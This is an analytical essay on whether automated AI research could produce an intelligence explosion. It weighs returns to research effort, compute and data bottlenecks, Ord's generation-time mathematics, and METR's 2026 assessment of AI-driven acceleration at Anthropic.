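The estimates of *r* come from years in which the number of researchers at AI companies doubled or tripled annually. Full automation could multiply that number a thousandfold almost at once, and the new researchers would be copies of a few models. The historical data don't show that *λ* would stay the same under those conditions. If copies duplicate one another's work more than people do, both *λ* and *r* would be lower. Lambert's doubt that anyone could find useful work for hundreds of agents also concerns *λ*.

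Some evidence comes from a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. An AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its returns then fell much faster than people's, and after spending a few thousand dollars, including the cost of its experiments, it made hardly any further progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where agents quickly take the ones within reach and sending more agents to the same tree achieves little.

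If that holds generally, running more copies adds little to the loop, and most of the acceleration has to come from making each AI better. But the agent's results come from a single run on one small model, and a better model might find improvements that are harder to reach. METR also warns that such tests may overstate agents' abilities, since agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use.

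In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) collects further evidence on large groups of agents and concludes that adding agents helps to solve many problems quickly but does much less to solve harder ones. The gains on hard problems shrink fast and may stop altogether, whereas the models that predict an explosion assume that they continue. He admits that there are few experiments so far and that the results may change.

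How much this matters depends on what AI research mostly consists of. If Clark is right that it is largely patient engineering, a company has thousands of separate problems and needs to solve many of them quickly. If progress instead depends on a few difficult ideas, a million agents may be little better than a hundred at finding them. Past values of *r* average over both sorts of work, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if one sort became almost effortless and the other did not.

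For this reason Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts". Suppose a training run splits its computing power equally between two processes, and AI is good at improving only the second. Even if AI eliminates the computing power needed for the second, the whole run is only twice as efficient. Some methods also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can make it at most twice as fast. AI might be quickest to improve the parts where changes are easy to test, such as the code that runs finished models, and slower to improve the basic design of the network, where a proper test is expensive. During such a spurt *r* could be well above 1, and anyone measuring it would see the signs of an explosion. It would then drop below 1 once the easy parts were nearly perfect, unless AI had by then become good at improving the rest.

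## Whether computing power, data, human judgement or time would hold the loop back

The estimates that put *r* above 1 mostly count researchers as the only input to research. An AI company also needs chips for experiments, data for training, people for whatever AI cannot yet do, and time for each training run to finish. A company with millions of automated researchers could run short of any of these. Premise 4 is that none of them would hold the loop back.

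### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Taxis and drivers are strong complements. If a firm hires more drivers but buys no cars, the extra drivers help only until every car is on the road day and night. AI research may be more flexible. Extra researchers could partly make up for a shortage of computing power by designing experiments more carefully, trying ideas on smaller models and stopping unpromising runs early, but they would still need some computing power to run the experiments.

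Economists often combine the two inputs in a formula. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally at the start, it reads:

research effort = (0.5 × *C*^*ρ* + 0.5 × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*C* is computing power for experiments and *L* is labour, both as multiples of today's amounts. The exponent *ρ* (rho) equals 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are perfect complements, and a higher elasticity means one input can more easily replace the other. The table shows research effort relative to today's when the number of researchers grows and *C* stays at 1.

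| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even if researchers and chips were perfect substitutes, ten times the researchers would produce only 5.5 times the research, because half of the original effort came from the chips. If *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many researchers are added. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates from other parts of the economy imply ceilings between 2 and about 100 times today's pace. An estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing implies a ceiling of roughly six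 times today's pace. A company that reached such a ceiling would get a large speed-up, but the pace would then fall as discoveries got harder to make on the same chips.

### What four AI companies bought

Nobody has measured *σ* for AI research directly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer it from the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their analysis, if *σ* is above 1, the loop keeps accelerating on a fixed supply of chips when *r* is above 1, as in the simpler model. If *σ* is below 1, it keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without any automation.

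Whitfill and Wu's method relies on prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade. A company that can easily replace labour with computing power will respond by buying far more of it for each employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. The elasticity is the size of this response. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated it at 2.58. With that value in the formula above, ten times the researchers would do about 4.6 times the research.

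Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure. As frontier models grow, a small experiment may reveal less about what works at the frontier, so the useful quantity might be the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They measured this by dividing each company's research computing power by the computing power it used to train its models. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra large experiments.

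The two answers differ because chips became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. If they were buying chips, they were switching to the cheaper input, as buyers do when they can substitute. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, they were spending more on something whose cost rose every year because the frontier was moving so fast, which suggests they had no good alternative.

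On this second account, more efficient software would let a company do more with each research run and each frontier run. But the problem would remain, because the company could fit no more near-frontier experiments on its chips than before.

The data are too weak to show which account is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They based this on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that is closer to nine times as much for research as for training. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements.

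When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, their estimate of the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes the inputs complements, though only narrowly. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 still implies a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace, so it would hardly restrain the early stages of an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both researchers later wrote with Cunningham, calls their findings on this question inconclusive.

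### Do the experiments have to keep growing?

Forethought had already considered the possibility that only experiments near the scale of the largest training runs are informative, and gave two replies. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's computing power. Second, if large experiments were essential, progress should have slowed already. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply, yet algorithms seemed to keep improving.

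This second reply is better because it is based on something that happened. But it assumes that the measured improvement came from new discoveries. The improvement could also have come from old discoveries that produced larger gains as training runs grew.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence for that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate was that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, they removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements less than doubled efficiency. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as one built on the LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Even with published estimates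 for improvements they had not tested, the total was less than a 100-fold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared models of different sizes. A transformer needed about an eighth as much computing power as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. If this trend is extended to the training budgets of 2023, the transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and the amount of data added another factor of 3.7. Together, the transformer and this rule account for 88% of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer whose training runs had stayed very small would have become perhaps 20 times as efficient over the whole period.

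Their results make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving, because the measured rate depends on which model is used for comparison. In a series of transformers of one fixed design, each trained with more computing power than the last, efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, even though nobody has invented anything new. It does not rise at all compared with a slightly simpler transformer.

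So the steady progress that Forethought relies on may not show that researchers managed with fewer large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues add that a limit on computing power could also stop people from discovering improvements, because some of the best ones look unimpressive in small tests. For example, the rule for dividing computing power that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 was wrong for large models, partly because they had worked it out on small ones. Chan and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that people can already extrapolate from very small experiments. Both points are fair, because the extrapolation worked well enough to guide the field, but by 2023 anyone who still followed the rule was wasting nearly three-quarters of their computing power.

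The networks that Gundlach and colleagues trained had at most 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 itself rests on a very long extrapolation. Their study also covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. It shows that past estimates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to progress with a fixed supply of chips, but it does not show how much progress would remain.

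Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with an equation that makes the extreme assumption that better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. Automated researchers might then invent better methods that nobody could use until more chips arrived.

### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI, showed how much the treatment of computing power can change the forecast. They considered the case where *σ* is exactly 1, so there is no ceiling. Computing power made up about two-thirds of research spending, so in this case only the remaining third of research effort responds to extra labour, and the effective value of *r* is a third of the usual estimate. Chan and colleagues' central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to 0.4 to 0.6, and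 the loop fades.

This deduction disappears if more efficient software also lets a company run proportionally more *useful* experiments. Doubling efficiency then gives the company twice the researchers and twice the experiments, and *r* returns to its original value. So the answer again depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments because they think more modelling of the same poor data will not settle this. One would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much each group discovers. Another would test how well methods developed on small models work on large ones. A third would separate gains due to better training data from gains due to better algorithms, since a loop that depended on better data might be harder to sustain.

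Cunningham and colleagues don't expect a complete answer, because checking that a method works at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. They suggest cheaper trials, such as one that uses AI agents as the researchers. Companies could also ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would only be opinions, but these managers choose between staff and computing power every quarter.

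Until someone runs such tests, the estimates rest mostly on judgement. Forethought guessed that *σ* is between about 0.83 and 1, which would mean that a shortage of computing power matters little at first and a great deal later. It gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

If computing power were scarce, the loop could continue, but its speed would depend on the supply of chips, which has been growing about threefold a year. AI progress could therefore still be very fast by ordinary standards, but it would be limited by how quickly factories and power stations could be built. Governments can monitor these much more easily than software. Local opposition can also slow construction, and in the first three months of 2026 it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

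### Data and the limits of self-made practice

Language models got most of their knowledge from human writing, and the supply is running short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Experts can write demonstrations for models to imitate, but will struggle to demonstrate skills that no human has.

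Post-training on problems that a computer can check partly gets around the limit on data. The model trains on its own attempts at these problems, so more computing power produces more training data. In mathematics and programming, checking is fast and takes little computing power.

Much of AI research has the same advantage, because an agent that changes training code can measure whether the model now trains faster. In biology the equivalent check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment with an ambiguous result. Ord thinks performance may level off wherever a computer cannot score the output, even with unlimited computing power. He also points out that training data leave out a lot, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words or that depends on a particular situation.

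A shortage of data might not stop an explosion in programming, mathematics and the checkable parts of AI research, but it could stop the gains from spreading to medicine, politics or business, where nobody can quickly produce large numbers of marked examples.

The loop could still run short of data if most improvements come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress looks hard to repeat, since a company can filter the junk out of its training text only once. But developers can keep building new practice tasks for models, and AI could help. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the opposite view, that most algorithmic progress has consisted of getting more out of the same data.

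### The work that people keep

Thorstad's tenfold limit on how much a process can speed up applies only if the slow part remains a tenth of the work. In AI research, people's share of the work could keep falling. If it fell to 5%, the limit would be 20-fold, and at 1% it would be 100-fold.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in the loop as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. An improvement in AI can make it cheaper to run on the tasks it already does, or it can shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. If AI only becomes cheaper to run, a company can run more and more agents, but they all wait for the same few people. Greater ability raises that limit because less of the work depends on people. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it covers only how far AI labour can replace human labour.

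This makes the kind of improvement as important as the amount. It also weakens some standard calculations, including the one in which each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers, because they assume full automation from the start. A loop that began before full automation would need to keep gaining new abilities to reach it. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that automating both software and hardware research could set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks, if automation advanced quickly enough.

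Research taste, especially the choice of what to work on, may be one of the last things to be automated. It is hard to teach through practice that an AI generates for itself, because it may take a year to learn whether a research programme's direction was right, and nobody finds out what the rejected alternatives would have achieved. Smaller choices, such as which of two experiments to run next, give quicker feedback, and early tests suggest that AI is getting better at them.

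Better taste would also ease a shortage of computing power. Forethought describes a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their level of the field were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the quality of researchers matters to the dispute over computing power because estimates of *σ* come from hiring *more* people, and so provide little evidence about what much better researchers could do with the same chips.

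People might also choose to keep some of the work for themselves. Ord lists rules that a government or company could impose, including meaningful human control, a monthly limit on capability gains, and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels. If a person must approve each new training run, the loop can go no faster than that person can understand what they are approving. Such approval is a less dependable limit than a shortage of chips, because competition gives companies a strong reason to drop it.

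### How long each trip round the loop takes

Even with ample chips, data and skill, each cycle of the loop takes time. Chan and colleagues consider long training runs the most significant delay. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model through post-training. Forethought argues that better algorithms could also make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. But a company has to divide the gains from better algorithms between speed and capability. If training becomes twice as efficient, it can produce an equally capable model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

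In August 2026 Ord analysed how generation time, the time each step of feedback takes, affects the mathematics of an intelligence explosion. Real feedback comes in steps, but most models of an explosion use equations in which capability rises continuously, as if every tiny gain instantly helped to produce the next. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before it can get louder again. Over 30 metres this takes about a tenth of a second, so people barely notice the steps, whereas a step in AI development can take months.

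In the continuous equations, growth only slightly faster than exponential can reach infinity on a definite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. This cannot happen if each trip around the loop takes a fixed amount of time, because only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

Growth can still be faster than any exponential. Suppose each trip around the loop takes three months and squares the system's capability on some scale. A system that starts at 2 would reach 65,536 after a year and more than four billion three months later, but its capability would never become infinite.

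To reach an asymptote, generation times have to shrink towards zero, and they have to do so fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. If trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they keep getting shorter, but their total has no limit. If each trip takes half as long as the one before, the total is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many parts. He proves that growth reaches an asymptote exactly when two things hold:

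- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains in capability add up to an infinite one.

The gains can even get smaller on every trip, provided their sum has no limit.

Ord's clearest illustration comes from Solomonoff's paper of 1985. Suppose automated researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They run on the computers they are improving, so they now think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on. The times add up to four years:

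2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In this example, computing speed would be infinite at the end of year 4. This will not happen, because the eleventh doubling would have to take about 17 hours and the twenty-first about one minute, including the time to manufacture and install the new chips.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. That makes an asymptote unlikely, but it is little reassurance about growth that falls short of one. A loop whose *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n* to capability satisfies both of Ord's conditions, yet it takes about a century to reach its asymptote. After a million trips and more than 13 years, it has gained only about 14 units. The loop that squares its capability every three months would be far more alarming, though it has no asymptote. Ord says that merely making AI research ten times as fast, without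 changing the shape of the curve, would put a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

### The phases of an explosion and where it might stop

If generation times can fall a long way but not to zero, Ord expects an explosion to start from the exponential growth that human researchers produce. As AI takes over more of the work, each trip around the loop gets shorter, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again but much steeper than before, provided each trip still multiplies capability by about the same factor. Finally, progress levels off as the system approaches some upper limit.

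Solomonoff's example shows how steep the third phase could be. If no doubling could take less than a month, the first five would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a little under four years in all. Speed would then double every month, which is still a 4,096-fold increase each year, until something else limited it.

The final limit could be at very different heights. Ord mentions several:

- Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.
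- The best possible use of the Sun's resources might fall well short of what a whole galaxy's would allow.
- The best silicon chip may be far below the limits of physics, and the best neural network far below the best possible algorithm.
- Training data might lack the information needed for some skills.
- The first system might have weaknesses that stop its improvement before any of these limits matter.

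Nothing in Ord's list suggests that the result of an intelligence explosion would be close to all-knowing and perfectly rational, as people who discuss the idea sometimes assume. Two explosions might end at quite different levels of intelligence.

Ord recommends that governments consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks with checkable answers. Doubling time is a more familiar measure but not a good replacement, because it combines the length of each trip around the loop with the size of the gain. In the squaring example, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while every trip still takes three months.

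Ord also warns against reading too much into any measurement. Whether growth heads for an asymptote depends on the whole course of the process, and the loop could become stronger or weaker after this year. Close to the threshold, tiny differences lead to completely different outcomes, and existing measures of capability are rough and noisy. He would therefore also look at how the loop's strength is changing, and at how quickly and how far companies could still shorten each trip around the loop.

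## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators from METR unusually close access. They spent eleven weeks at the company trying to find out whether its models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence so far on premise 2, that AI's skill at research feeds into the next system. It offers less evidence on premise 1, that AI will match the best people at designing AI.

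### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not try itself.

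Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", those whose results a computer or a language model can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

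Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed such details because they could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since a rival would learn a lot from knowing which methods had worked, but the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

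### How solid the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the measurement look more precise than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

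When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, in which case part of the doubling would be the company catching up. Its models now score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

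The scores might also reflect a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, was well ahead of the earlier trend in programming. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's possible explanations included a fluke, AI making Anthropic's research faster, and Anthropic using an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company that increases computing power this much gets some of its future progress early and can't keep repeating the increase.

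Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the old pace of progress. That reading is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included. Anthropic's analysis gave an estimate of about 1.7 when it used fewer unreleased models, and adding the newest ones raised it to 1.9. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

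But progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of it in three. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. They first appeared in 2024, when AI was giving researchers much less help. So a new training method can apparently speed up progress by as much as METR measured at Anthropic, even when AI does little of the research.

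### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but it guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if Anthropic were improving its models at twice the earlier pace, it would have reached about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

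One researcher told METR in an interview that coding up a single idea could once take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, but that with AI the staff now tried many more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

AI was still mostly helping people do research. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers this finding significant. It bears directly on premise 4, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so outsiders can't see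 how METR dealt with the main worry about that premise, which is that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs.

The result surprised some close observers. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who had not expected the result to surprise anyone. The acceleration may have started earlier than Anthropic's public statements implied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

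### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Ajeya Cotra argued the day after the assessment came out that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. She reaches an uplift of roughly tenfold in three steps.

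Cotra first separates software from computing power. More training compute and more efficient software both raise effective compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three units from software. If computing power used to contribute half as much as software, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

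The second step estimates how much more labour a given speedup in software research would take. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so making researchers faster does not speed up research by the same factor. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

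Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, *r* is 1, and AI doubles the pace of software progress. At the start, this takes an uplift of four. After six months, the software is 1.7 times as efficient as it would have been without AI, and further gains are harder by the same factor. Research effort must then be about 3.5 times the normal amount instead of twice, which takes an uplift of 12. Cotra's own estimate for October 2026 is about ten, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

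Cotra uses an uplift of ten to mean that work speeds up as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. This is more than a tenfold increase in staff would achieve, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Starting from METR's lower figure of 1.4, the first two steps give an uplift of only about three. The assumption about computing power matters even more. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as its share of spending suggests, the uplift must equal the cube of the software speed-up, so between 8 and 27. If researchers and chips were perfect substitutes, an uplift of three to five would be enough. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5, no amount of extra labour could make research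 more than twice as fast, so a software speed-up of 2.5 or 3 would be impossible.

If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, a shortage of computing power cannot have been as severe a limit as the most pessimistic estimates implied. It may still become that severe, because the shortage limits progress more as labour grows. Going from two to three times the software progress takes an extra uplift of two or less if researchers and chips are perfect substitutes, and five under Cotra's assumption.

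Cotra notes that her figure fits well with reports from Anthropic's staff, who told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is weak support, because the staff voted with emoji in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### Code, opinions and finished models

Anthropic had published more systematic figures earlier in the year. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

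Anthropic says eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The staff don't all agree on the quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by the following spring. Some of the extra code also does things nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former rate, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody was going to spend that long on them.

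Writing code is also only part of the job, so producing eight times as much of it speeds up the whole job by far less than eight times. If an engineer used to spend half her time writing code and now does that half eight times as fast, she finishes the same work in 56% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa gives a more favourable estimate, arguing that on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies an uplift of more than two times from coding agents alone.

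In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, on the kinds of project they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a real fourfold uplift would lead its author to expect powerful AI much sooner. The essay suggests surveying employees who understand exactly what "uplift" means, even if they are not a representative sample, and adjusting for low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy.

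METR had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff on similar grounds. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. Looking back, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The gap between speed and value is to be expected if people use AI most where it helps most, which is often on less important tasks.

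Controlled trials are more reliable than opinions, but they have become hard to run. In August 2025 METR began a trial that compared developers' speed with and without AI tools (METR 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of the tasks without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most reluctant to work without it, so METR thinks the trial underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered.

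The various measures give quite different numbers.

| What people measured | When | How many times more or faster |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | Spring 2026, against 2024 | 8 |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own output | March 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic staff's emoji votes on their own speed | October 2026 | 12 |
| Technical workers' estimate of their own speed | Spring 2026 | 3 |
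| The same workers' estimate of the value of their work | Spring 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability scores | Year to October 2026 | 1.9 |
| The same, with other developers' models included | Year to October 2026 | 1.4 |

Much of the spread arises because each measure covers a different stage. Faster coding speeds up only part of a researcher's work, faster researchers speed up part of the research, and faster research contributes part of the progress. At Anthropic, for example, Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. A tenfold uplift and a doubling of progress can therefore both be true. The argument for an explosion depends on models improving, which only the last two rows measure.

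### Whether AI can choose the research as well as do it

METR's result concerns tasks whose answers can be graded, and AI has been improving fast on these by every measure. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizons, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the models' abilities were still improving exponentially. METR's original plot had shown the time horizon doubling every four months.

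If AI progress were feeding on itself, each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last. Steady doubling, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, does not show that acceleration. Anthropic says the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, but the three models it uses as examples, released about a year apart, show the reverse. The time horizon rose from four minutes to an hour and a half between the first and second models, which is about 4.5 doublings, and then to 12 hours with the third, which is three. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they show how easily the choice of starting point can produce a trend.

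Premise 1 also requires AI to be good at work that nobody can grade automatically, such as deciding what to study next. In one of METR's new tests of such work, Newsroom America reports, models had to design new evaluations of AI, as METR itself does, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier in the year, an AI system showed the same weakness in shadow evaluations by Kapoor's team. It managed the engineering, but the original researchers gave its papers very low marks.

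Even work that passes an automatic check may not be good enough. SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, uses automatic tests to check solutions. METR found in a March note that about half of recent AI agents' passing solutions were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

The most impressive result on the other side comes from a safety project, published by Anthropic in April 2026, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of that gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of agents' working time and $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with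 one another.

The agents did much more than carry out instructions, but the problem was of a kind that suits AI. People chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress. The agents also worked for roughly ten times as many hours as the two people. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and a result on small models helps the next system only if it works at full scale.

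Anthropic also tested research judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

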